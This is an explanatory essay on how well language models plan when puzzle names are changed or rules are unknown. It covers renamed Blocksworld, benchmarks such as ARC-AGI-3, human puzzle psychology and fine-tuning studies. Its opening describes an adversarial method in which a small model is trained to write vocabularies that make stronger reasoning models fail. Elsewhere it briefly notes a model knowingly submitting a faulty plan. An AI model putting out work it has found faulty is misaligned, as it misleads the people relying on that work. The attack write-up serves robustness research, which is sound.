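Random names show the typical effect of replacing the words. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) looked for the worst names by training a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write whole vocabularies that would make a stronger model's plans fail.

At each step of training, the small model wrote four vocabularies. The researchers used each one to rename the parts of a planning problem, then gave the problem to DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model. A vocabulary earned 2 points if DeepSeek's plan failed and none if it succeeded. It gained up to about half a point more for names far in meaning from the originals and lost 0.1 points for each duplicate or missing name. Training then made the small model more likely to write vocabularies like the higher-scoring ones. A program checked that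 every renamed problem in the final tests still had a solution.

The tests used three easy puzzles: Blocksworld with up to five blocks; Unlock, in which an agent on a grid has to fetch a key and open a door; and Go To Object, in which the agent only has to reach a particular object. The table gives success rates when the models wrote a whole plan without help. The researchers got the "prompted" names by asking the same small model for deceptive names before this training.

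| Model and puzzle | Ordinary names | Random words | Prompted names | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Unlock | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Go To Object | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini, Unlock | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| o4-mini, Go To Object | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
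| Qwen3-Next-80B, Blocksworld | 91% | 28% | 48% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Blocksworld | 93% | 21% | 41% | 12% |

Obadinma and Zhu say their replacement names can cut success by over 70%. In one of the worst cases, DeepSeek-R1's success rate on Unlock fell from 83% to 14%, a relative drop of 83%. Only about a third of the 24 combinations of model, puzzle and prompting method in the main results show a relative drop of over 70%. When DeepSeek-R1 acted one step at a time and received the result of each action, it still reached the right object 92% of the time.

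The vocabularies transferred to models that had played no part in the training, which suggests that reasoning models share some weakness. It is less clear why some names cause failures. The optimised names were long strings of joined words, but those that caused failures were on average shorter than those that didn't, so length is a poor explanation. In one Blocksworld vocabulary that defeated DeepSeek-R1, "on" became "suddenlyfurnacesundermine", and the piece "frosting" appeared in the names of both an action and a block. Names that share pieces may be easy to mix up. The model's working included the remark "Perhaps the objects are not what I think", and it finally submitted a plan that it had already found to be faulty.

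The researchers also asked the models to replace the strange names with sensible ones, then posed the problem again in the new words. On Go To Object, this raised o4-mini's score from 60% to 98%, so the model could work out what most of the names meant when that was its only task. By contrast, GPT-4 in 2024 was given the correct translation but had to translate and plan in the same answer.

Obadinma and Zhu take this to mean that models understand the renamed puzzle but fail to plan in it. The evidence is weaker on Blocksworld, where translation raised DeepSeek-R1 from 33% to 55% and o4-mini from 40% to 64%, less than half of what each had lost. Another model judged that only about half of the translated names matched the originals in meaning, even though it was told to accept any common object as a match for a block.

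### A small loss for Gemini and large ones elsewhere

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer puzzles when the words were replaced, while other models solved less than half as many as before. These results can all be right because the studies measured different things.

Random renaming estimates how well a model does on average across possible vocabularies. Obadinma and Zhu instead searched for vocabularies on which models do close to their worst. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems under 95 out of every 100 vocabularies, but only 20% under the other five. Its average is 86.5%, so a random test would probably find almost nothing wrong, while a good search would find the vocabularies under which it solves only 20%. The average is the better guide to ordinary use, but the worst case matters more if someone hostile can choose the names, or if we want to know whether a model follows the rules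 regardless of names, as a classical planner does.

But the search can't explain most of the difference on Blocksworld. Random words alone cut gpt-oss-120b's score from 93% to 21% and Qwen3-Next's from 91% to 28%, and the optimised names lowered the scores only a little more. These are average-case losses, on towers of five blocks or fewer. On Blocksworld problems with up to hundreds of blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 with the original words and 31 with random strings. The model's strength, or something in its training, seems to matter far more here than how the names were chosen.

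Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, though possibly in different versions, and its results suggest that problem size matters too. On small Blocksworld problems with random words, it solved 63% as many problems as it did with the original words. On large ones with random strings, it solved 3 instead of 19, or 16% as many. Errors that build up over a long plan would produce this pattern. If renaming lowers the chance of getting each action right from 99.9% to 99.5%, a ten-step plan succeeds 95% of the time instead of 99%, but a 200-step plan succeeds 37% of the time instead of 82%. Gemini's small loss is more impressive because it came on long plans.

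Whether misleading words are worse than meaningless ones depends on the model and the task. o1-preview did better with the Mystery words than with random strings, and o4-mini did better with the prompted names than with random words on two of the three puzzles. The prompted names may have kept some of the original meanings, since the model that wrote them had read the original problem. Other studies found the opposite. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that Mystery Blocksworld was the hardest version for Qwen3-32B, and that the deceptive words made its reasoning longer. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to work out the state of a game several steps ahead, and random strings did less harm than either dictionary words or placeholders such as "term1". Random strings have no meaning that could mislead a model, and they may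 be easier to tell apart than "term1" and "term2".

Corrêa and colleagues used only random strings, so their study doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro would handle misleading names. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test Gemini, and they trained their vocabularies against a weaker model. A fair test of the worst case would be to run their search against Gemini on the same 360 problems. Neither study gave the renamed problems to people.

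## Unfamiliar worlds explored step by step

The prompt for a renamed puzzle still states every rule, however strange the words. In some other tests, the solver has to find out how a world works by acting in it. A solver given the current situation s and the function γ can plan before acting. Without γ, it has to carry out an action a to learn what γ(s, a) is, and it may need many such experiments before it can plan.

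A player in such a world has to choose actions that reveal something, infer the rules from the results, remember them, and then find a series of actions that reaches the goal. Sometimes the player also has to work out the goal. A weakness in any of these can ruin the final score, so a low score does not necessarily mean the player plans badly. Even when GPT-4o could look up every rule in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tasks, it solved only about half as many by acting step by step as by writing out a whole plan.

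Some games test experimentation and inference but require very little planning. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science*, dlouapre tested 12 models on a card game with a hidden rule. On each turn, the model proposed a card, got feedback, and decided whether to risk a guess at the rule. Scores varied widely, and reasoning ability alone didn't explain the differences, because some models guessed recklessly and others were too cautious.

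### A haunted house with nine rooms

*Haunted House* (2025) is a text game in which the player has to find a key and get out of a house without entering the room with the ghost. Paul-HenryP (2024) gives the rules in *Haunted house*. The house is a three-by-three grid of rooms, and the player moves one room at a time, never diagonally. The exit is in the starting room. Players know all this from the beginning, so they have to discover where things are rather than what their actions do.

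Players learn what is nearby through messages. "There's a ghost nearby" means that the ghost is in an adjoining room. Another message appears only when both a ghost and a key are nearby. A key on its own produces no message until the player finds it. Players also have to remember other messages that can appear during the game. The ghost stays where it is unless a message says otherwise.

Columns run from A to C and rows from 1 to 3, and the player starts in C1, the top right corner. Suppose the player moves down to C2 and learns that both the ghost and the key are nearby. One must be in B2 and the other in C3. The player can safely find out which is where by going back through C1 to B1, which adjoins B2 but not C3. A ghost message in B1 means that the ghost is in B2 and the key in C3. If there is no message, the key is in B2. The player has to plan a detour to get information, and then notice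 that getting no message is also a clue.

Of 98 people, 31.6% escaped. Seven language models made 140 attempts in total, and only one, by Claude 3 Opus, succeeded. Preliminary tests suggested that o3-mini-high, an early reasoning model, might do better than these models but worse than people. The 29 people whose moves were examined more closely made fewer random or illogical moves than the models did.

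The gap between people and models is far too large to be due to chance, but the models are now old. The gap also can't measure robustness, because the models could hardly have scored lower and nobody played a more familiar version. Most people failed too. No one seems to have published a test of newer models on this game. They would probably do much better, since keeping track of nine rooms is easier than many of the puzzles GPT-5 can solve.

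### Exploring before the goal is known

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, designed a test that partly separates learning the rules from planning with them. They call the general method WorldTest and their collection of problems AutumnBench. AutumnBench has 43 small worlds on coloured grids, including growing plants, sandcastles, and the strategy game Nim. Chance affects what happens in 19 of the worlds.

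The solver first explores a world with no goal and no score, for as long as it likes. It can reset the world to its starting state at any time, so it can try one action, reset, try another, and compare the results. When the solver is ready, it faces one of three tests in a related world. It knows in advance which kind of test is coming, but not the details.

In the prediction test, the solver sees a sequence with parts hidden and picks the correct final picture from six options. In the planning test, it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the third test, a rule changes partway through, and the solver has to say when. Each world has all three tests, for a total of 129 problems. A solver that predicts well but can't reach the target arrangement probably knows the rules and has trouble planning. One that fails at both may never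 have learned the rules.

The researchers compared 517 people with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. People did better overall, and more computation helped the models in only some of the worlds. Poor exploration could explain this, because further reasoning can't replace observations a model never made.

However, the human score is higher than a typical person's. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* reports that 20 people tried each problem and that the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores. They wanted the baseline to represent an engaged participant. But if only five of the 20 people solved a planning problem, the human score for that problem would still be perfect. So the gap between the models and a typical person was probably smaller than the published one. People also used a graphical display, while the models received text. All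 three models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### A hundred games adapted from app stores

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on games that resemble popular ones. The researchers started with 7,500 games from the Apple App Store and Steam, kept 100 with many good reviews and suitable rules, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions. People played these and asked for corrections until each game worked. The researchers keep 90% of the games private so that developers can't train models on them.

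In the study, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. Since the models were too slow for live play, the game paused after each second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next actions. The models also received a description of the game, so they did not have to discover everything themselves.

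The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the models took at least 12 times as long as people. That percentage depends heavily on how the researchers combined the games. For each game they calculated

score = 100 × model's score / median human score

with anything below 1 raised to 1 and anything above 10,000 lowered to 10,000. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root. Suppose a model scores 30 on 65 games and nothing on the other 35. Its geometric mean is 30^0.65, or about 9.1. If the researchers had raised low scores only to 0.1, it would be about 4.1, while the ordinary average would be close to 20.

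The models' scores varied widely across games. On 30 to 40% of the games, they scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they reached 10 to 30%, and they beat the median person on a few easy ones. They did worst on games that people had rated as demanding in memory, planning or learning how the world works. Those ratings don't separate planning from other difficulties, because a game that needs planning may also need good vision and quick reactions, and the models had to commit to a full second of play at a time. The comparison also predates GPT-6 and its rivals, which have closed the gap with people on the one test of this kind that has published scores for them.

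### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games released in March 2026. Players are told which actions are available, but not the rules or the goal. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*. By November, *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, showed GPT-6.2 at 100% and three models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

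Much of this improvement depends on memory. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July because the set-up discarded its reasoning after each action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model, with its earlier reasoning kept and its older history summarised, solved all six levels of a game on which no leading model had officially got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a larger difference with GPT-6 Astra.

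| Model | Score with only its own notes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other notes-only scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The best scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The same is probably true for Claude Fable 5.2, though ARC Prize's list doesn't include its set-up. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. So most of its failures with notes alone came from losing track of earlier work rather than from an inability to infer the rules or plan.

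In its notes, GPT-6 Astra recorded where the controls were and what each one did, then wrote plans as short lists of changes to make in order. In a further test, it could also write and run programs, which the people tested could not do. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for the guards' patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is very close to building a formal planning problem from observations and then searching it.

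An open model can also do well with an explicit procedure of this kind. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, had copies of an open Qwen model test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions. They saved the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files for later use. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, without any training on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many design choices together, so we can't tell how much the files contributed.

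### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public who played the games in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people beat it, usually out of about ten, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that every person can solve every game. In the 25 games with published results, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

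The score also measures efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize compares a model's number of actions with the median among people who completed that level, and a model that uses fewer actions can earn up to 115%. Because this median leaves out people who got stuck, a model that scores 100% has done far better than a typical person, who would fail to finish many of the games. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort and with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

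The games may no longer have been entirely unfamiliar. The scored games are private, but 25 others are public, and people and programs had submitted nearly a million attempts at those by the time ARC Prize published its human results. Claude Opus 5 jumped to 30% in July, and Anthropic didn't explain why. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible factor. If developers did train models for this kind of game, the models would have had practice at exploring similar games, though each private game would still have new rules. The scores are strong evidence that the best models can now learn new rules by experiment, but weaker evidence about kinds of worlds they haven't been trained on. ARC Prize itself notes that its games involve no chance and have fixed goals.

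Many smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55% on it, compared with 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from given examples. The model may lack a separate skill of exploration, but the test set-up may also explain part of the gap. GPT-5.6 had shown a similar gap, with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and much of it came from how the set-up handled the model's memory.

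### Worlds described in words

Most of this evidence doesn't come from problems posed in words. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that the benchmark's designers deliberately left out anything that relies on language. The app-store games combine a written description with screenshots, so a model may fail because it misreads a picture. Only the haunted house presents the same world in words to both people and models.

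Words create expectations. A player who reads about a crank will expect it to turn something, which can help or mislead, as the names in a renamed puzzle can. A model that learns the behaviour of coloured shapes has no such expectations. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, derekjames reports that models up to Claude Opus 4.8 struggled badly with the first main puzzle of a text adventure. They had to find a handle, fit it to a crank in another room, and turn a rotating room until its openings lined up with the doorways. This is one person's test, has no human sample, and predates GPT-6.

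*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports more recent results from a different game, called Haunted Inn. The player places guests in rooms to discover hidden taboos, including one about guests who carry lanterns in the mirror room. Over five attempts, the best human player's top score was 100 and average was 50. GPT-6 Astra's top score averaged 91.7, and its overall average was 43.3. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also reached 100. It averaged 80 with a method called EvoTest and 35.3 with a simpler set-up. The human got the perfect score on the first attempt and did worse afterwards, so luck probably played a part. Even so, a model that comes close to the best human player on a game like this is probably better at it than the typical player.

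## How unfamiliarity affects people, and how sound the human figures are

Changing a puzzle's story can make the puzzle much harder for people, even when its logic stays the same. Psychologists showed this in the 1970s and 1980s with puzzles about monsters. Their experiments also showed that people's scores depend heavily on how they take the test.

### Monsters and globes

In 1974, John R. Hayes and Herbert Simon began publishing experiments on puzzles that had the structure of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi but a different story. Three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes, and each monster has to end up with the globe that matches its size. The monsters pass globes to each other in Monster Move and change the sizes of the globes they hold in Monster Change. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of both puzzles,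 which correspond exactly to those of the Tower of Hanoi.

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Move one disk at a time | Pass one globe at a time | Change one globe at a time |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | If a monster holds two globes, only the larger can move | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| A disk can't join a smaller disk on a peg | A globe can't go to a monster holding a larger one | A globe can't change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

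In Monster Move, the globes act as disks and the monsters as pegs, with the largest globe as the smallest disk. In Monster Change, the monsters act as disks and the three possible sizes as pegs. Every version has the same 27 arrangements with the same legal moves between them.

Suppose the small monster holds the large globe, the medium monster holds the small globe, and the large monster holds the medium globe. The shortest solution in Monster Move takes five moves:

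1. The small monster passes the large globe to the large monster.
2. The medium monster passes the small globe to the small monster.
3. The large monster passes the large globe to the small monster.
4. The large monster passes the medium globe to the medium monster.
5. The small monster passes the large globe back to the large monster.

The solver has to undo a step that looked like progress. The first move puts the large globe where it belongs, but the large globe then blocks the medium one and has to move away again.

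People took about twice as long on average to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared more versions and found much larger differences. Although the logic was the same, the hardest version took an average of 29.39 minutes, 16 times as long as the easiest, which used ordinary disks and pegs and took 1.83 minutes.

### Rules that fill the memory

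The 1985 paper attributes these differences to how much people have to keep in mind. To check a move in Monster Move, a person compares the sizes of two globes, which takes longer if different monsters hold them. In Monster Change, the person has to imagine a globe at its new size before comparing. People took longer to judge whether a single move was legal when they had more things to picture.

The extra time per move was too small to explain a sixteenfold difference alone. But people who were still struggling to remember the rules couldn't plan even two moves ahead. They moved slowly, often illegally, and ended this phase as far from the goal as they had started. Once they knew the rules well, they usually finished within about a minute, whichever version they had. Most of the difference between versions came from how long people took to learn the rules that well.

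The timing of people's last five moves supports this explanation. They typically paused, made two quick moves, paused again and made three more. In the example above, each pause would come before a move that clears the way for the next one. This pattern did not appear earlier in the attempt.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model of this process, with a working memory that holds about five items. If L is the number of items a move requires and b is the memory's limit, the chance of losing any one of them is

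p = 1 / (1 + 10^(b − L))

An unlearned rule takes up to four places in Monster Move and five in Monster Change, while a learned one takes one. If picturing the globes takes two more places and b = 5, the chance of losing each item in Monster Change falls from 99% before the person learns the rule to 1% afterwards.

The model's moves correlated with people's at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. This supports the theory only moderately, because the researchers used data from people to set some of the model's values.

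Having no picture of the problem may matter as much as the unfamiliar story. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people three versions with a standardised computer display, and Monster Move was still the hardest. They suggest that people can work out most of the Tower of Hanoi's rules by looking at it, but have to learn each Monster Move rule separately. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people solved Monster Change in half the time when they could manipulate the objects directly instead of using paper and pencil.

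### Knowledge that people fail to use

Familiarity can also get in people's way. The psychologist Karl Duncker showed this in experiments on functional fixedness, the tendency that may have held people back on the *MacGyver* problems. In the best-known experiment, people had to fix candles to a door using things on a table, including tacks and small boxes. The solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People found it less often when the boxes were full of tacks and other items than when they were empty. The objects were the same in both cases, but people could more easily see a box as a shelf when it wasn't already being used as a container.

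Another of Duncker's problems concerns a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story with the same solution as the tumour problem. In it, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on every road would blow up a large force, so he sends small groups along many roads to arrive together. The table shows how many people then solved the tumour problem with converging rays, counting partial solutions.

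| What people received | Number of people | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story to refer to, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story memorised with two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The story memorised with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The story memorised alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |

The 15 people without a hint remembered the fortress story as well as the 12 who got one. But most of them didn't connect it to the new problem, and 12 of the 15 said that using the stories hadn't occurred to them. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found a significant benefit from the hint. Language models showed a similar weakness when they could identify a step as impossible but complied with the request anyway.

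The story also seems to have narrowed people's thinking. In the experiment where people could refer back to it, they proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 from people who had no story. This is harmless when the remembered solution works, but it could make it harder to solve an altered puzzle where that solution fails.

People are also poor at noticing that two puzzles share a structure. Only 2 of Gunzelmann and Blessing's 37 participants could accurately describe the similarity between three versions of the Tower of Hanoi after solving 12 problems in each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, consistently identified four of eight puzzles after researchers replaced all their names. The comparison is rough because the model had probably read a great deal about those puzzles.

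Practice on one version still helped the 37 people solve the next, so they learned something they couldn't put into words. The benefit can be slow to appear. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), practice on a Move puzzle did not help people on their first attempt at a Change puzzle, but did help by their third.

### People and renamed planning puzzles

Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on the ordinary version of Blocksworld, so their human score of 78% does not measure how people would do on Mystery Blocksworld. The idea that people would cope with the strange names is inferred from other puzzles, where the evidence is mixed.

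Changing the names in a puzzle does not always make it harder for people. When James Greeno and other psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals in the river-crossing puzzle with elves and men or other pairs of creatures, they found no measurable effect on solution times or on the moves people made. But the rules still made sense in the new story, because an elf can get into a boat just as a missionary can.

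*What's the Problem?*, an article in the *American Journal of Psychology*, comes closer to testing unfamiliar meanings. People solved the standard Tower of Hanoi with disks, a version about exchanging clothes and a version about a tea ceremony, all with equivalent rules and the same sequence of moves. They did as well with the clothes as with the disks but worse with the tea ceremony, which was unfamiliar to them. They also did worse as the demands on working memory increased. Practice on the disks or the clothes helped with later versions, but practice on the tea ceremony didn't.

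Mystery Blocksworld is probably more like the tea ceremony than the elves, because its new names don't help the solver make sense of the rules and it has no picture. Most people would probably be slower and make more mistakes, especially if they had to work in their heads. With paper, they could invent their own names or draw the arrangement, and some might realise that they were stacking things.

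These results are another reason not to treat a model's difficulty with new names as proof that it only matches patterns. People reason, yet a new story could make a puzzle take them 16 times as long. o1-preview took 2.8 times as long on Blocksworld with random strings as on the ordinary version. That isn't unusual compared with the human delays, though the model also solved far fewer problems with the random strings.

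The human experiments mostly measured how long people took to solve a puzzle, while the tests of models mostly measured whether they solved it. Without a time limit, people who find a renamed puzzle hard may still solve it, only more slowly. With a short limit, the same difficulty would lower their success rate. A model can hit a similar limit when it runs out of tokens.

### Practice, feedback and help

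The monster experiments also allowed more mistakes than most tests of models do. Across four monster problems, people averaged 8 to 14 illegal moves and 13 to 18 legal ones per problem. Whenever they broke a rule, they had to take back the move and see the rule again, which helped them learn. If they had been required to write a complete plan at the start for a validator to check, many would presumably have failed, as GPT-4 often did.

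Practice makes a large difference too. Greeno found that people needed an average of 3.6 tries at the missionaries puzzle before they could solve it twice in a row without an error. A baseline from first attempts may measure how quickly people learn the rules more than how well they plan. Models also usually get one attempt, but they may have been trained on thousands of pages about the puzzle.

Models and people do not always get the same help. Collins and colleagues showed GPT-3 a dozen or more human answers before each prompt, but did not show people those examples. The Blocksworld test gave both an example, but people also had a chance to notice mistakes when they rebuilt their plans from a list. The Blocksworld participants could earn a bonus, so they probably tried harder than people answering the online car wash poll.

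The human figures also depend on who took part. The small technical group that attempted *CreativityBench* and the people who came to a university campus for the altered riddles were not random samples of the public. Even the large online sample in the car wash poll included only people willing to answer. We don't know how much the results would differ for other groups.

### One person, a majority or the best of several

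Researchers also combine people's answers in different ways. On the *MacGyver* problems, the human score ranged from 65.1% for one randomly chosen person to 98.8% when a problem counted as a success if at least one person succeeded on it.

If each person solves a problem with probability q, independently of the others, at least one of n people will solve it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for five people, and the probability that at least three of them succeed.

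| One person | Majority of five | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% | Almost 100% |

This choice can greatly change how robust people appear. Suppose individuals solve 80% of familiar problems and 40% of unfamiliar ones, a loss of 40 points. The majority score would fall by 62 points, but the best-of-five score would fall by only 8. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the figures would differ in practice. But a researcher who uses the best of several people on both versions could easily miss a large drop in the typical person's score.

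The ARC-AGI-3 rule of keeping any game that at least two people beat has a similar effect. If ten people tried each game and each attempt had a 42% chance of success, the average for the public games, the rule would keep about 96% of the games.

A single answer from a model is best compared with a single answer from a person, and the best of ten model answers with the best of ten people's answers. The second comparison is still imperfect, because ten people differ in knowledge and skill, while ten answers from one model share the same training.

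### When a human lead depends on rereading

In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) show how much these choices can matter even on short questions. They re-examined a 2024 study in which Dentella and colleagues found that people understood simple statements better than language models did. In one item, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The official answer is no, because the statements don't mention anyone kissing her.

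Goldberg and colleagues gave the original questions to 120 people online. Only half could look back at the statements while answering.

| Solver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | 90% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |

OpenAI's o1 got everything right. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the original study overestimated people's comprehension, since people mostly reread a sentence when they have failed to understand it. That is fair for ordinary reading, but taking the text away gives models an advantage, because a model can still use every word when it answers. When both had the text, people did slightly better than GPT-4. Letting people reread is clearly fairer for planning problems, since the aim is to test whether they can work out a plan, not memorise the rules.

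The researchers also found that the original study had underestimated the models. Two people rescored the models' longer answers and judged that 25% of the original scores were ungenerous or wrong. But some of the rescoring looks generous. They defend an answer that says Mary was kissed partly because she might have witnessed or joined in when Cleo kissed Alice. Guessing that someone kissed Mary back is reasonable, but the answer gives a poor reason for it.

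Dentella and colleagues labelled seven other sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical without reporting any human judgments. When Goldberg and colleagues asked their 120 participants about these sentences, the average judgment disagreed with the label on six of the seven. The participants agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 more often than with the labels. This is Goldberg and colleagues' strongest warning for planning research, because assumptions about what people would do on a renamed puzzle could be just as wrong.

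The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026), also concludes that the apparent weaknesses of models may come from the design of the test and from assumptions about people. This explanation best fits the comparison with GPT-4, where a change in procedure reversed the order of people and the model. It is much less likely to explain the early Blocksworld results, where people's lead over GPT-4 was far larger.

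### A fair test of people and models

A fair test of robustness would give both people and models the same planning problems in ordinary and renamed versions. Each person should see only one version, chosen at random, because practice on one could help with the other. The renamed version should explain the rules in the same style as the ordinary one, so that only the names differ. Including short invented words as well as random strings would help, since a person may misread a 16-character string without having trouble planning.

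People should be able to reread the rules and use paper, just as a reasoning model can write out its working. Both should get the same examples, number of attempts and feedback, if any. Researchers should report the average score on single attempts first and give majority-vote or best-of-several scores separately. The ordinary problems need to be hard enough that scores don't bunch near the maximum.

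Such a study would need more people than the 50 in the Blocksworld test, but not an impractical number. If the true success rate fell from 78% to 58% after renaming, about 80 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a fall to 68% would take about 300 per version, and showing that people's success rate fell less than a model's would usually take more. Recording each person's time would also show whether those who solved the renamed version needed much longer.

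## Experiments on training and on the inside of models

Even a fair test of people and models would not show how many similar problems were in the model's training data. Researchers can know this if they train a model themselves, instead of guessing how common such problems are on the web. If every plan in the training set has between 3 and 16 actions, a problem that needs 17 is out of distribution in length.

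Few researchers can afford to train a large model from scratch. Most take one a company has already trained on general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. In planning studies, an example is usually a problem followed by a correct plan, and the model learns to predict the plan word by word. The researchers know what is in their own examples but not everything in the earlier text, so failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a fine-tuned model fails on a new puzzle, it hasn't learned to solve it from either source, but a success may depend on something in the earlier text.

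Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of novelty: new problems from a familiar puzzle, new names for its actions and objects, and new puzzles with their own rules. Training carries over to some of these much better than to others.

### Larger versions of a familiar puzzle

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested only the first kind. They generated 28,000 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks, used a classical planner to find the shortest plans, and fine-tuned a small model, Gemini 1.0 S, on all but 2,500 of them. The model solved 96.3% of problems of that size. A copy fine-tuned on logistics problems with one or two packages solved 99.8% of new ones. They also trained copies on larger problems.

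| Test problems | Model trained on smaller problems | Model trained on problems of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 8–9 blocks | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| Blocksworld, 8–20 blocks | 34.2% | 67.0% |
| Logistics, 3–5 packages | 10.8% | 63.4% |

The second column of scores helps separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity, which tests of commercial models can seldom do. On problems with 8 to 20 blocks, the model trained on small problems scored 62 points lower than on familiar sizes. A copy trained on large problems still fell 29 points, so roughly half of the 62-point drop came from the problems being harder and half from their being unfamiliar. In logistics, unfamiliarity accounted for more of the drop, about 53 of 89 points. These splits are approximate because they depend on the percentage scale and on how much training each copy received.

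Training on large problems carried over to small ones. The copy trained on problems with 8 to 20 blocks solved 98.3% of problems with 3 to 7 blocks, slightly more than the copy trained on those smaller problems.

Bohnet and colleagues found that illegal moves on the larger problems came mostly early in the plan, and they suggest that the model was overwhelmed from the start. This is weak evidence, because if a third of plans succeed and every step carries the same risk of error, nearly two-thirds of first errors will fall in the first half of the plan.

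Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, tested all three kinds of novelty. They extended *PlanBench* with more puzzles and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model, on 4,000 problems from each of eight puzzles. All the training plans had 3 to 16 actions.

| Test problems | Valid plans | Plans with no impossible action |
|---|---|---|
| New problems needing 3–16 actions | 99.3% | 99.8% |
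| New problems needing 17–32 actions | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Two puzzles absent from the training set | 0% | 20.1% |
| Blocksworld and logistics with new names | 0% | 0% |

On the longer problems, the Blocksworld score fell from 98.5% to 13.5%. The model did best on Childsnack, the puzzle about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where it still solved 66.0%. It handled the allergies correctly but often left some children unserved when there were more than in training. It had apparently learned how to serve a child but not to continue until every child was served.

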